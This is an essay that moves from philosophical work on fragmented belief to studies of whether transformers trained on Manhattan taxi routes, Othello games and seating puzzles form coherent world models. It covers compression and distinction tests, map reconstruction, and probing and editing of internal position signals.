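None of this shows that she would be better off unified, because that depends on which credence she would end up with. Suppose her evidence supports 0.3, and the 0.8 comes from a habit of reading too much into dark clouds. With a unified credence of 0.8, she would pay 80 cents for tickets that, given her evidence, are worth 30 cents on average. Her expected loss would be 50 cents a ticket, wherever she was and whoever sold it. While she is divided, she makes that mistake only in the garden. A unified credence of 0.3 would be better still, if she could reach it.

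### Could she just trust her eyes less?

Perhaps the driver could get the same benefits by trusting her eyes less. If she knows that nine in ten pools seen on hot, dry roads are mirages, she can have a credence of 0.1 that this one is real. That might be enough to make her slow down, which is only a small inconvenience, but not enough to make her phone the water company. She gets every benefit of division from a single credence function, and no bookmaker can exploit her.

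This reply seems right for a mind that can set its own credences. But Egan's argument is about people who are "stuck forming beliefs in an unreliable way", and degrees of belief don't solve the problem for them. Suppose that seeing the pool fixes the driver's credence in water at 0.9, whatever else she knows. Suppose she also thinks that if there is water on such a dry day, the chance that it came from a burst main is 0.9. As long as she keeps that opinion, coherence requires her credence in a burst main to be at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the error still spreads, in only slightly weaker form.

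But degrees of belief weaken the third step of the argument. If the driver is only 0.9 confident that the road is wet, she has not ruled out a dry road. As she drives on and the pool keeps receding, she can revise her opinion without relying on a second fragment. Division still helps her until that evidence arrives, if it ever does.

A mind could separate its beliefs by source, without judging whether any of them is true. For example, it could send whatever comes from the eyes to the fragment that guides the next movement. A defender of unity might also argue that if a mind can tell which beliefs to confine, it could use the same information to lower its confidence in them, but this argument works only if the mind judges beliefs one at a time.

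### True beliefs in the wrong place

Separating beliefs by source would confine true beliefs as well as false ones. A true belief doesn't help if it is in the wrong fragment, as when the friend tried to check email during a power cut despite knowing the power was out.

A little algebra shows when confinement is worth it. Suppose a new belief has a chance r of being true, and that letting it guide one more action gains 1 if it is true and loses c if it is false. Letting it spread pays on average when r is greater than c(1 − r), or

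r > c/(1 + c).

If a mistake does as much harm as a success does good, a belief should spread whenever it is more likely true than not. If the harm is nine times the good, the belief should spread only if its chance of being true is above 0.9. Our eyes are right about ordinary things nearly all the time, so confining every belief they give us would be a bad policy. The argument for confining beliefs is much stronger in poor light, on hot roads and in other conditions where our eyes are often wrong, and for actions where a mistake would do serious harm.

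Egan accepts that it is usually better for well-supported information to be available for more purposes, but adds that it should be available for the right ones. Someone driving around Baltimore needs their beliefs about Baltimore and can do without those about New Brunswick. Having only the New Brunswick beliefs available would be a disaster. Egan doesn't know how to measure this. Counting the fragments that contain a belief wouldn't work, because one fragment may guide far more behaviour than another.

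He also suggests that division could help people live with philosophical conclusions they can't act on. A student persuaded in a seminar that nothing causes anything could keep that belief for seminars and rely on ordinary beliefs when playing billiards. But a unified student who was merely unsure about causation could do much the same, so this example, like the mirage, supports division only if the student can't settle for a middling credence.

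The same goes for another of his examples, in which it is safer to act on the belief that a predator is nearby even when the evidence is against it. If staying near a predator is 100 times as bad as running away, a unified animal can act cautiously without a false belief by running whenever its credence in a predator is above 0.01.

### A historian's preface

Philosophers have also used fragmentation to defend people against the charge of holding inconsistent beliefs. In the preface paradox, a historian has good reason for every claim in her book. She also knows that she makes mistakes, so she writes in the preface that at least one of her claims is false. Her claims and her preface can't all be true. Many philosophers conclude that holding inconsistent beliefs can be rational.

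Lai (2025), in *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox*, denies this. He argues that if Anna's mind is divided, the rule that all her beliefs must be consistent doesn't apply, because it assumes a unified mind. If her mind is unified, and she has every claim and all its support in view at once, then she has no good reason to believe what she wrote in the preface. Either way, he concludes, her rational beliefs are not inconsistent.

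He concludes too much about the divided Anna. Even if no rule forbids her beliefs from conflicting, they cannot all be true. It would be safer to conclude only that she is not irrational to hold them.

His treatment of the unified Anna is doubtful too. Suppose the book makes 300 claims, her credence in each is 0.99, and she treats them as independent. Her credence that they are all true should then be 0.99^300, or about 0.05. As with the lottery tickets, a single coherent credence function can make her almost sure of each claim and 95% sure that there is a mistake somewhere. Lai objects that if mere possibilities of error undermined belief, nobody could rationally believe that there was still furniture in a room they had just left. But one error per hundred claims is an ordinary rate for a historian, and it is far higher than the risk that a thief has just emptied the room.

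He points out that such a preface would be absurd in a book of two claims, because the author can keep both in view. It would also be absurd because the chance of a mistake in two claims at 0.99 is only about 2%. So an observer who hears Anna stand by each claim and by her preface doesn't need to describe her with fragments.

### Division as a stable pattern

The gardener is different, because no single credence fits her behaviour. An observer who assumed she had one opinion about rain, plus some noise, might average her two credences and get 0.55. Someone with that credence would refuse to pay 70 cents for the ticket and refuse to sell it for 40. The gardener would pay 70 cents at home and accept 40 at the office, so she doesn't act on a credence of 0.55 in either place.

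The gap would also persist if the observer asked her repeatedly, unlike a gap caused by random slips. Her prices should stay near 80 cents in the garden and 30 cents at the office.

*Seeing and believing* argues that division can protect a mind from its own mistakes. If that is right, a mind could stay divided for that reason, and greater intelligence alone would not be a reason to expect a single model underneath. The gap might remain in a cleverer gardener, or in the same one with more time to think. It would be reasonable to expect it to close if limited processing power were the only reason for fragments. This doesn't mean every division is useful. Lewis's two conflicting ideas of north didn't protect him from any mistake, as far as anyone can tell.

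## Taxi routes that fit no street plan

A neural network can answer millions of questions about a town, starting each one afresh, whereas a person would eventually get tired or notice that the answers conflict. Researchers can also choose everything the network learns from. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues used these advantages to test whether a network that gives nearly perfect directions around Manhattan must have worked out the street map. They studied **sequence models**, which learn to continue sequences such as sentences, games or lists of turns, and concluded that a model can give such directions without having worked out the map. Several later studies use their tests or dispute what the tests show.

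### A world of states and rules

The tests apply to any world that a **finite automaton** can describe. A finite automaton has a finite set of states, a starting state, and rules for which steps are allowed in each state and where each step leads. For example, in a city block with two-way streets along its four sides, the states are the four corners and the steps are north, south, east and west. A taxi at the northwest corner can go east to the northeast corner or south to the southwest corner. From the northwest corner it can therefore go "east, south, west" but not "east, east", because no street leads east from the northeast corner.

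A taxi ride also has a destination, and the taxi may stop only there. The state must therefore include both the taxi's location and its destination, which makes 4 × 4 = 16 states, plus one for a ride that has ended. The same construction gives Manhattan about 21 million states.

Vafa and colleagues say that a network has *recovered* such a world if, after every possible history, it allows exactly the continuations that the automaton allows. A trained network gives every step at least a tiny probability, so they counted a step as allowed if its probability was above 1%.

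This definition depends only on what the network would output, so it is a version of the as-if criterion. A long continuation is a string of next steps, so a network that is right about the allowed next steps after *every* history has recovered the whole world. Because this requires every history, a score of 99% on a test of single next steps does not establish nearly complete knowledge.

### A guesser with a near-perfect score

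A simple game shows why this is a mistake. Two players take turns dropping disks into a grid with seven columns and n rows until the grid is full. The only illegal move is to drop a disk into a full column. A guesser who never looks at the grid picks each column with probability 1/7.

With 1,000 rows, a column can hold any number of disks from 0 to 1,000. The share of possible grids with no full column is (1000/1001)^7, or 99.3%, and every guess is legal on those grids. The guesser therefore scores over 99% on next moves without using any information about the grid.

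Next moves are a weak test here because very different grids allow the same ones. Suppose two grids are empty except for the first column, which has 10 disks on one grid and 11 on the other. Each column holds 1,000 disks, so any sequence of up to 989 moves that is allowed on one grid is allowed on the other. The shortest sequence that separates them is 990 consecutive disks into the first column, which exactly fills it on the first grid and overfills it on the second.

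John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved the general theorem in the late 1950s. Two histories are equivalent if exactly the same continuations are allowed after both. A set of allowed sequences comes from some finite automaton exactly when histories fall into finitely many groups of equivalent ones, and the smallest such automaton has one state for each group. So for any two of its states, some continuation is allowed from one but not the other, though that continuation may be very long.

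So an observer could work out the states of a world from the allowed sequences alone. The theorem also suggests two tests of a network. It should allow the same continuations after any two histories that lead to the same state, and when two histories lead to different states, the continuations it allows should differ as they do in the world.

### Compression and distinction

**Sequence compression** tests whether a network allows the same continuations after two histories that end in the same state. On the four-corner block, suppose two taxis are bound for the northwest corner. One starts at the southwest corner and goes east, and the other starts at the northeast corner and goes south. Both are now at the southeast corner, where they can go north or west. If the network gives "west" a probability of 40% after the first ride and 0.5% after the second, then with a cut-off of 1% it allows the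 turn for only the first taxi and fails the test.

Manhattan has too many possible continuations to check them all. Vafa and colleagues had the network generate 30 continuations after one history, then checked whether every step of each was allowed after the other history. The pair failed if any step was forbidden. The score is the average pass rate, and it tends to overstate the network's performance because checking more continuations could only reveal more failures.

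**Sequence distinction** tests whether a network correctly captures how the valid continuations differ between histories that end in different states. Take one taxi at the southeast corner and another at the southwest corner, both bound for the northwest. Within two steps, two continuations are open to the southeast taxi but not to the southwest one: "west" and "north, west". (Longer sequences that begin with one of these don't count.) Suppose the network correctly forbids "west" for the southwest taxi but allows it "north, west", as though a street led west out of the northwest corner. It has found one of the two real differences, so its *recall* is 1/2. If it also allows "north, north" for the southeast taxi alone, it draws two distinctions but only one is real, so its *precision* is also 1/2.

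The guesser shows why a network should have to pass both tests. It allows the same moves after every history, so its compression is perfect, but its recall is zero because it never distinguishes one history from another.

### Training on three kinds of route

The Manhattan map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, counting each link from one intersection to the next as a street. Each link had one of eight compass directions, and no intersection had two exits in the same direction. Each training example contained the names of the starting point and destination, followed by a list of directions such as "N, NE, E" and an end-of-ride marker. The networks received no coordinates or map.

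City records of taxi rides in early 2014 gave the starting points and destinations but not the routes between them, so the researchers constructed routes in three ways.

- *Shortest paths* took the shortest route for each recorded ride, which gave 2.9 million examples.
- *Noisy shortest paths* added imaginary traffic to the streets, in 50 different patterns, and took the shortest route under each. This gave 31 million examples.
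- *Random walks* ignored the taxi records. Each walk started at a random intersection, took random turns, and counted wherever it ended as the destination. This gave 91 million examples.

For each kind of route, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next direction. They then tested the networks on pairs of starting points and destinations that were not in the training data. Between 96% and 99% of the resulting routes were valid, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-paths network were the shortest possible.

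The networks also did extremely well on two older tests, but worse on the new ones. One older test checks whether the next turn the network rates most likely is legal. The other uses a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read a fact about the world, here the taxi's current intersection, from a network's internal activity.

| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
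| Favourite next turn is legal | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Probe reads the location correctly | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction: precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction: recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

Only the random-walk network could distinguish different states. Even that network allowed different continuations about half the time when two histories had brought the taxi to the same place with the same destination.

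The probe results don't contradict this, because information can be present in a network without affecting its output. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 networks on chess games and found that the board positions probes could read had no causal role in choosing the next move in most of them.

### How bad is a score of 0.50?

The random-walk network's compression score is weaker evidence against it than it seems. When Vafa and colleagues checked only the step right after the two histories, the network scored 100%. The inconsistencies appeared at later steps, and the test gives them many chances to occur. If a continuation is typically 50 steps long, 30 of them contain 1,500 steps, so a network that was inconsistent on about one step in 2,200, at random, would fail half the pairs.

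The size of the network's shortfall also depends heavily on the cut-off, which the researchers had to choose. The random-walk network's compression was 0.16 with a cut-off of 10% and 0.99 with one in a million. Balogh and Jelasity call the cut-off ad hoc and avoid it by having an opponent play legal chess moves chosen to provoke an illegal reply. None of their 24 networks always replied legally. Vafa and colleagues answer that no cut-off shows that the network recovered the map, because the very low one that gives nearly perfect compression also lets in so many false turns that recall drops to 0.11. The network had not recovered the map at one in ten thousand either, but it came much closer, scoring 0.79 on compression, 1.00 on precision and 0.97 on recall.

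The shortest-paths network raises a different problem, similar to that of interpreting a person whose desires are unknown. A shortest route never doubles back, so a network trained only on such routes may give a U-turn a probability below 1% whether or not it has learned that the street runs both ways. On the four-corner block, a taxi arriving from the west would have to make a U-turn to go west, but a taxi arriving from the north would not. The network could fail the compression test there because of what taxis usually do, even if it had learned the streets correctly.

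This explanation fits the paper's finding that the shortest-paths network did worse on compression at intersections with more two-way streets, where U-turns are possible. Similarly, a network that learns chess from good games cannot tell illegal moves from legal moves that are merely bad. The random-walk network avoids this problem because a random walker is as likely to turn back as to take any other exit. That network's results are therefore the best evidence in the study about whether a network has learned the streets.

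### Drawing the map

To make the failures visible, Vafa and colleagues tried to draw the street map that each network's routes implied. They had each network produce a route between each of 6,400 random pairs of intersections. These pairs were harder than those in the earlier tests, and about a fifth of the random-walk network's routes were invalid.

The drawing procedure starts with every intersection in its real position and no streets. It then follows each route turn by turn.

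1. If the intersection already has an exit in the direction the route requires, follow it.
2. If it doesn't, but the real Manhattan has one, add the real street.
3. If Manhattan has none either, add a false street to whichever nearby intersection lets the route continue for the most steps.
4. If the intersection has no room for another exit, or the route ends in the wrong place, give up on the route.

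Much of the procedure favours the network. It starts with the true locations of all the intersections, uses real streets wherever it can, and adds a false street only when a route can't be drawn without one, so valid routes alone would produce only real streets. It also has limits, because with enough extra streets it could fit almost any route. An intersection can have only one exit in each direction and only four exits in all (eight in a looser version), and no street can be longer than half a mile (or a mile).

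The resulting map doesn't look much like Manhattan. It has streets labelled "northwest" that head east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. With the strict limits, the procedure failed on 1,987 of the 6,400 routes from the random-walk network. This is more than the number of invalid routes, because false streets can fill up an intersection and leave no room for a real one. With the loosest limits, it still failed on 1,323.

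Some combinations of routes fit no map of this kind. Suppose a network sends one taxi a single step east from the library to the market, and another a single step east from the library to the station. Each route would fit a map on its own, but they can't share one because a street can't end in two places. As with the courier's three legs, you can't tell from either route alone which one is wrong.

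Even a few random errors in the network's routes could produce the map's odd angles. When the procedure adds a false street, it chooses the one that keeps the route going longest, without checking that the street points the way its label says, so a street labelled "northwest" can head east. To find out how much of the disorder came from such errors, Vafa and colleagues took valid routes, changed one turn at random in a fifth of them, and drew a map from the result. This map looked much more like Manhattan than the network's did, though the same share of routes contained errors in both cases.

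This control rules out the explanation that the network has the right map and occasionally writes down the wrong turn, but not that it has the right map and loses track of where it is. In an artificially corrupted route, all the turns after the wrong one still start from the right place, so a short false street to the next intersection will usually repair the route. Suppose instead that a driver has a perfect map but is half a mile from where she thinks she is. All her later turns will fit the place she has in mind rather than her actual location. To make sense of her route, the procedure would have to add a long false street, and after enough such routes it would wrongly conclude that her map was hopeless.

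### Forcing the taxi off its route

A single wrong turn may leave a driver lost if they have memorised routes instead of learning the streets. To test the network for this weakness, Vafa and colleagues gave each move a fixed probability of having the network's choice replaced with another legal turn. They used only replacements that still let the taxi reach its destination within the length limit. In the harsher version, the replacement was the legal turn the network had rated least likely. The table gives the share of routes that were valid in this version.

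| Chance of a detour at each move | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| 1% | 66% | 64% | 100% |
| 10% | 6% | 4% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 51% |

When the replacement turns were random instead, the random-walk network completed 74% of routes at the highest detour rate, and the other two networks still completed none.

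MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding* (2024), a news article about the study, quotes Vafa as saying that closing just 1% of the streets cut accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%. The experiment actually gave each move a 1% chance of a detour, rather than closing 1% of the streets. The shortest routes averaged about 38 moves, so about 0.99^38, or 68%, of them would have had no detour. The shortest-paths network completed 66% of its routes, give or take five points, so it seems to have failed on most of the routes that had a detour.

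One would expect this behaviour from a traveller who had learned routes but not how the streets connect. The network trained on random walks is much harder to judge. It coped almost perfectly until half its moves were forced, and it still completed half its routes when an adversary chose three out of four moves.

More training also improves these scores. The original random-walk network saw each training example once. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, found that performance was still improving at that point, and trained networks on the same kind of data for six passes. With ordinary training, compression rose to 0.65, and the share of valid routes with 75% random detours rose to 85%. Training the network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn raised these figures to 0.71 and 95%. The 2024 scores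 therefore don't mark a limit on what such networks can learn from routes.

### Othello and seating plans

Vafa and colleagues also tested two existing networks that play the board game Othello, one trained on championship games and the other on artificially generated ones. Both did well on the older tests of next moves and probes. On the compression test, the championship network scored 0.00 and the other scored 0.98. When random legal moves replaced 10% of their choices, the championship network finished 5% of its games legally, compared with 97% for the other. So a network can pass the new tests, and they can reveal a difference that the older ones miss.

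As with taxis, the network trained on purposeful behaviour did worse. The MIT article suggests that networks trained on random choices may do better because their training data includes a wider range of possible next steps. Championship players avoid bad moves, so their games contain little evidence that those moves are legal.

The last test gave publicly available language models statements about how three people were arranged in three seats. A state is the set of seating plans consistent with the statements so far. For example, "A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2" leaves only one plan, and "A is in seat 1 and C is in seat 3" leaves the same one. A model that accepts "B is next to C" after one description should accept it after the other. For each state, the researchers tried up to five further statements, and a model passed only if its answers on all of them matched across the two descriptions.

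GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the statements fully determined the plan, but it scored 0.21 on compression and 0.56 on distinction recall. In the paper's table, the highest compression score among the eight models is 0.53, for Qwen 1.5 110B, although the paper's text states that no model exceeded 0.40. These models came out in 2023 and 2024, and their scores are not evidence of what current models can do.

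GPT-4's score does show more frequent inconsistency than the random-walk network's. Its verdicts could clash on only five statements, so a score of 0.21 means that they clashed on roughly a quarter of them, if clashes were independent. The researchers had the model choose its most probable word every time, so random slips in generating text can't explain the clashes. An access table for GPT-4 would have needed separate rows for different wordings of the same facts.

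### From muddled directions to a muddled map

Vafa and colleagues conclude that their taxi networks are "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City". They also conclude that the networks' world models are incoherent, and that this makes the networks fragile when the task changes slightly. The test scores imply that none of the networks had recovered the map, as the researchers define recovery. "Very far" seems fair for the two networks trained on shortest routes, although those networks' habits may account for part of the gap. It is more debatable for the random-walk network.

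On one reading, the claim that the networks have incoherent world models means only that their output fits no street map of the permitted kind. The reconstruction supports this, especially since Vafa and colleagues tried several settings. But on this reading, incoherence can't cause a taxi to get lost after a detour, because getting lost is part of the behaviour that the word describes. Norby made the same objection to explaining behaviour by fragments. The compression and distinction scores are still useful for prediction, since the network that scored best on them also handled detours best.

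On the other reading, a network contains something like a map, but the map is muddled and leads the taxi astray. That would explain the failures, and it seems to be what Vafa and colleagues mean when they call the trouble with detours a consequence of incoherent world models. MIT says more bluntly that the network gave its directions "without having formed an accurate internal map of the city". But all of the new tests examine output, and the only evidence from inside the networks, which came from the probes, went against this reading.

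The output also doesn't show that the networks had several consistent maps, as Lewis had two of Princeton. To find fragments like that, a researcher would have to choose conditions in advance, such as rides that start downtown, and show that all the routes in each condition fit one map. Vafa and colleagues didn't look for such a pattern.

Inferring an incoherent internal map from incoherent output requires assuming that a network with a good map would use it properly, and in particular that it would keep track of where the taxi is. The control with random errors doesn't test that assumption. Beckmann and colleagues examined the inside of the random-walk network and argue that the assumption is false.

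## What was found inside the taxi model

Beckmann and colleagues examined the inside of the random-walk network that Vafa and colleagues had released. They found a largely accurate map of Manhattan's streets and evidence that the network uses it to choose turns. They argue that the network produces bad routes because it fails to track the taxi's position on the map, mostly late in long rides when the destination is still far away.

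The network has 48 layers. At each step of a ride, every layer passes a list of 1,600 numbers to the next, and the last list determines the probabilities for the taxi's next turn. These lists are the internal activity that the researchers read and edited.

### Reading the taxi's position and changing it

To find out how the network records position, Beckmann and colleagues ran it on many rides and averaged its activity over all visits to each intersection. An intersection's *signature* is the difference between its average and the average over all intersections. On a new ride, they read the taxi's position by finding the intersection whose average was closest to the current activity. At layer 18, this identified the correct one of about 4,500 intersections 99.7% of the time. In another 6,000 rides, the method was right on at least 90% of visits for 99.6% of intersections, and on 78% of visits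 for the worst one.

This adds little to the original study's own probe result. A position that researchers can read from a model may also not affect its output, as was the case for most of Balogh and Jelasity's chess networks. To test whether it did here, the researchers changed the recorded position and watched where the taxi went.

Suppose the goal is one block east of intersection X and one block south of intersection T, so a taxi should go east from X and south from T. The researchers gave the network a ride that ended at X, then subtracted X's signature from the activity at layer 11 and added T's. The list of turns still led to X. If the network uses its recorded position to choose turns, it should now send the taxi south.

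In a set of 200 such cases, the network's top-ranked move was right for T 93% of the time after the edit, 8% of the time when the researchers used the signatures of random intersections instead, and never without the edit. They then tried nearly 25,000 cases covering 4,202 intersections. The edit worked in more than half of the cases for 94.0% of the intersections, and in every case for 66%.

These cases cover only moves made early in a ride, when the goal is one step away. Within that limit they are strong evidence, because only the recorded position was changed, and the taxi's next move changed to match.

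### From a list of corners to a street map

A map of a city includes the streets that join its intersections as well as the intersections themselves. The researchers therefore tested in three ways whether the model represented the streets.

First, they checked which exits the network associates with each intersection. They fed each intersection's average activity at layer 31 directly into the network's output stage, skipping the layers in between, and counted a move as allowed if its probability was above 1%. This gave exactly the right set of exits for 99.4% of intersections. A search for real intersections and streets could easily miss false ones, but false exits would have shown up in this check if they were common.

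Next, they tested whether the network had learned where the streets lead. They fed it a very short ride and replaced its activity with averages, so that the activity no longer described any particular ride. They then added the signature of one intersection, fed in a move such as "north", and looked for the intersection whose signature strengthened the most. This was the correct next intersection for 76.6% of the 8,934 streets they tested, and the correct one was among the five that strengthened the most for 93.3%.

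In the last test, the researchers trained a probe for each of the eight compass directions. Each probe used the model's activity during an ordinary ride to predict the signature of the intersection that a move in that direction would reach. The researchers kept a quarter of the starting intersections out of the training so that the probes could not memorise the answers for them. On these intersections, the probes were right 89.2% of the time. Probes trained on shuffled answers were right 0.03% of the time.

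The researchers recovered latitude and longitude from the signatures with a simple readout, but its typical error is about a tenth of the standard deviation across Manhattan, which is several blocks. That seems too coarse for a probe to pick the right corner out of 4,516 just by learning that "north" means "a little further uptown", so the probes are probably not supplying the map themselves.

The test with added signatures can give worse results as a network improves. When Beckmann and colleagues repeated it at different stages in the training of a smaller network, the share of streets with the correct intersection in the top five fell from 59% to 32%, while the probes' accuracy rose from 72% to 83% and the network got better at navigating. They conclude that passing this test is good evidence of a map, but failing it is not evidence against one. Their reason is that the test supplies only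 one earlier position and the network normally relies on several, though a sceptic may find the conclusion convenient.

They established this by erasing position information from the network's activity at earlier steps of rides about 30 moves long. The accuracy with which they could read the current position fell from 99.8% to 14.8%, but it was 91.7% when they left the last six positions intact. Erasing the record of past moves instead hardly changed the accuracy. So the network updates a running estimate of the taxi's position rather than adding up all the turns since the start.

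### A compass for the goal

A taxi needs more than the legal exits to reach its destination. The researchers found a separate signal for the direction of the goal, which they call a *goal compass*. They sorted rides into 16 groups by the bearing from the taxi to the goal, averaged the model's activity in each group, and found a plane in which the averages form a rough circle. The angle in this plane gives the bearing with a median error of 18 degrees, compared with 90 for guessing.

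The compass also steers the taxi. When the researchers set it to a chosen bearing and let the network make 12 moves, the taxi ended up in that direction from its starting point, again with a median error of 18 degrees. When they removed the compass, more than 99% of moves were still legal, but the share of rides that reached a goal 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%. Removing a random plane instead did not change that share.

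The network seems to choose turns by combining the exits at the current corner with an estimate of the goal's direction. Beckmann and colleagues argue that it meets two conditions philosophers have set for saying that something inside a system represents the world: its structure must match the world's, and the system must use the match. The evidence is strongest for the network's use of the taxi's current position. The experiments don't show that it plans a route by tracing streets ahead of time, and its estimate of the goal's direction would let it complete most rides without doing so.

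Beckmann and colleagues also found a setting that controls how much the taxi wanders. The network's routes meander, as random walks do. Changing the activity at layer 16 along one direction cut the average length of successful routes from 3.7 times the shortest possible to 1.3 times. Ramsey's observer, watching a traveller from outside, had to guess how much the destination was worth. Beckmann and colleagues could alter something that plays a similar part in the taxi's behaviour, without editing the map.

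### How a good map produces an illegal turn

The network has 4,516 signatures in a space of 1,600 dimensions, which has room for only 1,600 lines at right angles to one another. The signatures therefore have to overlap, an arrangement that researchers call *superposition*. Because of this overlap, recording one position affects the readings for others. The signatures are also concentrated in a small part of the space, with 90% of the variation among them in 244 dimensions. On average, the angle between a signature and its closest neighbour is 48 degrees.

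Suppose the network records the taxi's true position with a strength of 500. An intersection whose signature is 48 degrees away then registers at 500 × cos 48°, or about 335, even though the taxi isn't there. The true position leads by about 165. At a strength of 250, the lead is only about 83, so half as much stray activity can make the wrong intersection register more strongly than the true one.

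Both problems get worse on difficult rides. Stray activity grows with the number of moves taken. The position signal weakens when the goal is distant, the route is unusual, or many other signatures lie close to the true one. It weakens sharply when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go. Such steps make up 0.1% of steps on ordinary rides, but 5.4% on rides between random pairs of intersections, the kind Vafa and colleagues used to draw their map. They account for 57% of the illegal moves on those random rides. The random pairs are typically 32 moves apart, while rides in the training data typically start 9 moves from their goal.

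Many slips do no harm, because intersections with the same exits tend to have similar signatures. If the network confuses a corner with another that also has exits north and east, its next turn will still be legal, and it can usually correct itself using the positions it recorded a few steps earlier. Illegal moves happen when the confusion is worse. Beckmann and colleagues sorted 1,681 of them by the network's activity just before each one, then tested the explanation by clearing the stray activity and measuring how much the total probability of illegal moves fell.

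| What the activity shows | Share of illegal moves | Fall in illegal probability after clearing |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong intersection with an overlapping signature is strongest | 25% | 80% |
| The true intersection is strongest, but others still influence the turn | 24% | 90% |
| An unrelated intersection is strongest | 29% | 63% |
| A signal to stop the ride is active, with a lot of stray activity | 16% | 74% |

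In most of the remaining 6%, the network gave illegal moves a total probability below one in a thousand, but random sampling picked one anyway. The researchers could also cause illegal moves on rides that were going well by weakening the position signal and adding noise.

In their rerun, 81% of rides between random pairs reached the goal and 8.5% contained an illegal move. More than half of the unsuccessful rides therefore used only real streets but ran out of moves or stopped in the wrong place.

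The illegal moves may still account for the tangled map, because a network whose position signal has broken down can get several turns wrong in a row, whereas each control route had only one changed turn. One could test this directly by strengthening the position signal, generating the 6,400 routes again, and checking whether the drawing procedure still produces flyovers.

### Compression scores and distance

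The random-walk network did worst on sequence compression, where it seemed to treat two histories that had brought the taxi to the same place as if they had led to different places. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of histories from this test. In all 146, including the 94 that failed, the position they read from the network at the end of each history was the correct shared intersection.

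The problem arose later, in the 30 continuations that the test generates for each pair. Many of these continue for dozens of moves while the goal is still far away, which is where the position signal is weakest.

To check this, the researchers took two 12-move routes to each of 60 intersections and changed nothing but the destination.

| Moves to the goal | Typical length of a continuation | Illegal moves per thousand | Compression |
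|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 17 | 0.06 | 0.98 |
| 12–20 | 62 | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| 31–45 | 83 | 1.18 | 0.70 |
| 46–60 | 86 | 4.45 | 0.40 |
| 61–99 | 85 | 9.18 | 0.17 |

The same pairs of routes pass nearly every time when the goal is close and usually fail when it is far. If the network represented the two routes in a pair as leading to different places, it should have trouble at every distance.

The researchers also report a correlation of −0.957 between compression and the rate of illegal moves, across seven bands of distance. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because there are only seven points and almost any two things that get worse with distance would correlate strongly.

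A second finding is a reason not to interpret compression scores on their own. Very early in training, when fewer than 2% of its rides stayed on real streets, a smaller network scored 0.40 on compression because the two histories in a pair often led it to the same wrong continuations. The score then fell to zero and rose to 0.48 as the network learned to navigate. The column-guesser in the disk-dropping game showed that a misleading compression score was possible in principle, and this real network produced one not far below the 0.50 in the original study.

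### How much does losing track explain?

Beckmann and colleagues added the true intersection's signature at layer 11 after every move. If the network's only problem were losing track of the taxi, correcting the position this way should fix every error. In the detour test, an adversary tried to force three moves out of four.

| | Unaided | With the position signal strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Rides between random pairs with no illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% |
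| Rides completed despite detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression | 0.524 | 0.691 |

The original study put the detour figure at 51%, from a much smaller sample. Supplying the position removed about two-thirds of the rides with illegal moves, but only a quarter of the failures with detours and a third of the shortfall in compression. These fractions may understate the importance of position, since adding a fixed amount at one layer out of 48 is a crude way to supply it.

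A comparison between networks raises the same doubt. Beckmann and colleagues also examined a narrower network trained on the same random walks for six passes instead of one. On rides between random pairs, the wrong intersection was strongest at 0.56% of its steps, compared with 1.52% for the original. If compression mostly measured such slips, the narrower network should have done clearly better, but it scored 0.523 and the original scored 0.524.

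Some of the shortfall may come from the cut-off. When two histories leave the taxi at the same place, the model can give a legal turn a probability of 1.1% after one and 0.9% after the other. The pair then fails even if the model has the taxi's location right. That would fit the original network's much higher scores at lower cut-offs.

### The networks trained on shortest routes

This favorable result doesn't extend to the other two networks, and the other tests are consistent with that. With the same method of reading positions, only 12.7% of intersections were readable on at least 90% of visits in the network trained on shortest paths, and 17.1% in the one trained on noisy shortest paths.

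| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections readable on at least 90% of visits | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where editing the position usually works | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
| Next intersection correct, by probe | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Exact set of exits | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% |
| Median error when steering by the compass | 26° | 23° | 18° |

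The first row understates what these networks encode, because the result depends on the method used to read the position. On the shortest-paths network, Beckmann and colleagues got 92.3% with a trained probe, compared with 53.9% with their averaging method. But when they trained probes on three-quarters of the intersections and tested them on the rest, accuracy was above 99% for the random-walk network and only 50% and 33% for the other two. Editing the position with the probe's directions also worked less often than editing it with averages. These networks contain a good deal of information about where the taxi is, but not in a form that they use consistently across intersections.

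Only the compass works nearly as well in these networks as in the random-walk one, so they represent direction but not much of the street map. That fits their behaviour, since a taxi with a compass and a few habitual routes does well until someone forces it onto an unfamiliar street.

A single network can also develop abilities at different times. In the narrower network, after 3,000 of its 300,000 training steps, the exact set of exits could be read for 98% of intersections, but only 22% of intersections could be reliably distinguished from one another. The network apparently learns to group intersections by their exits before it learns to distinguish individual intersections.

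The kind of route in the training data seems to matter more than the amount. The random-walk network did better, and it had far more examples than the shortest-paths network. But the noisy-shortest-paths network went through its data five times, processing 8.4 billion words of training text against the random-walk network's 4.7 billion, and still learned little of the map. A random walk can go down any street from any corner, and the network can predict the legal turns only by keeping track of where the walk is.

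### Training on more than the next turn

Another remedy is to change what the network is trained to predict. A transformer can use the whole ride so far at every step, so ordinary training does little to make it condense the ride into a single summary of the taxi's situation. Teoh and colleagues added a small second network, used only during training, that predicts the main network's next internal state from just its current state and the next turn. This can succeed only if the current state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. They prove that a network that perfectly meets both the original training target and this new one must have such summaries.

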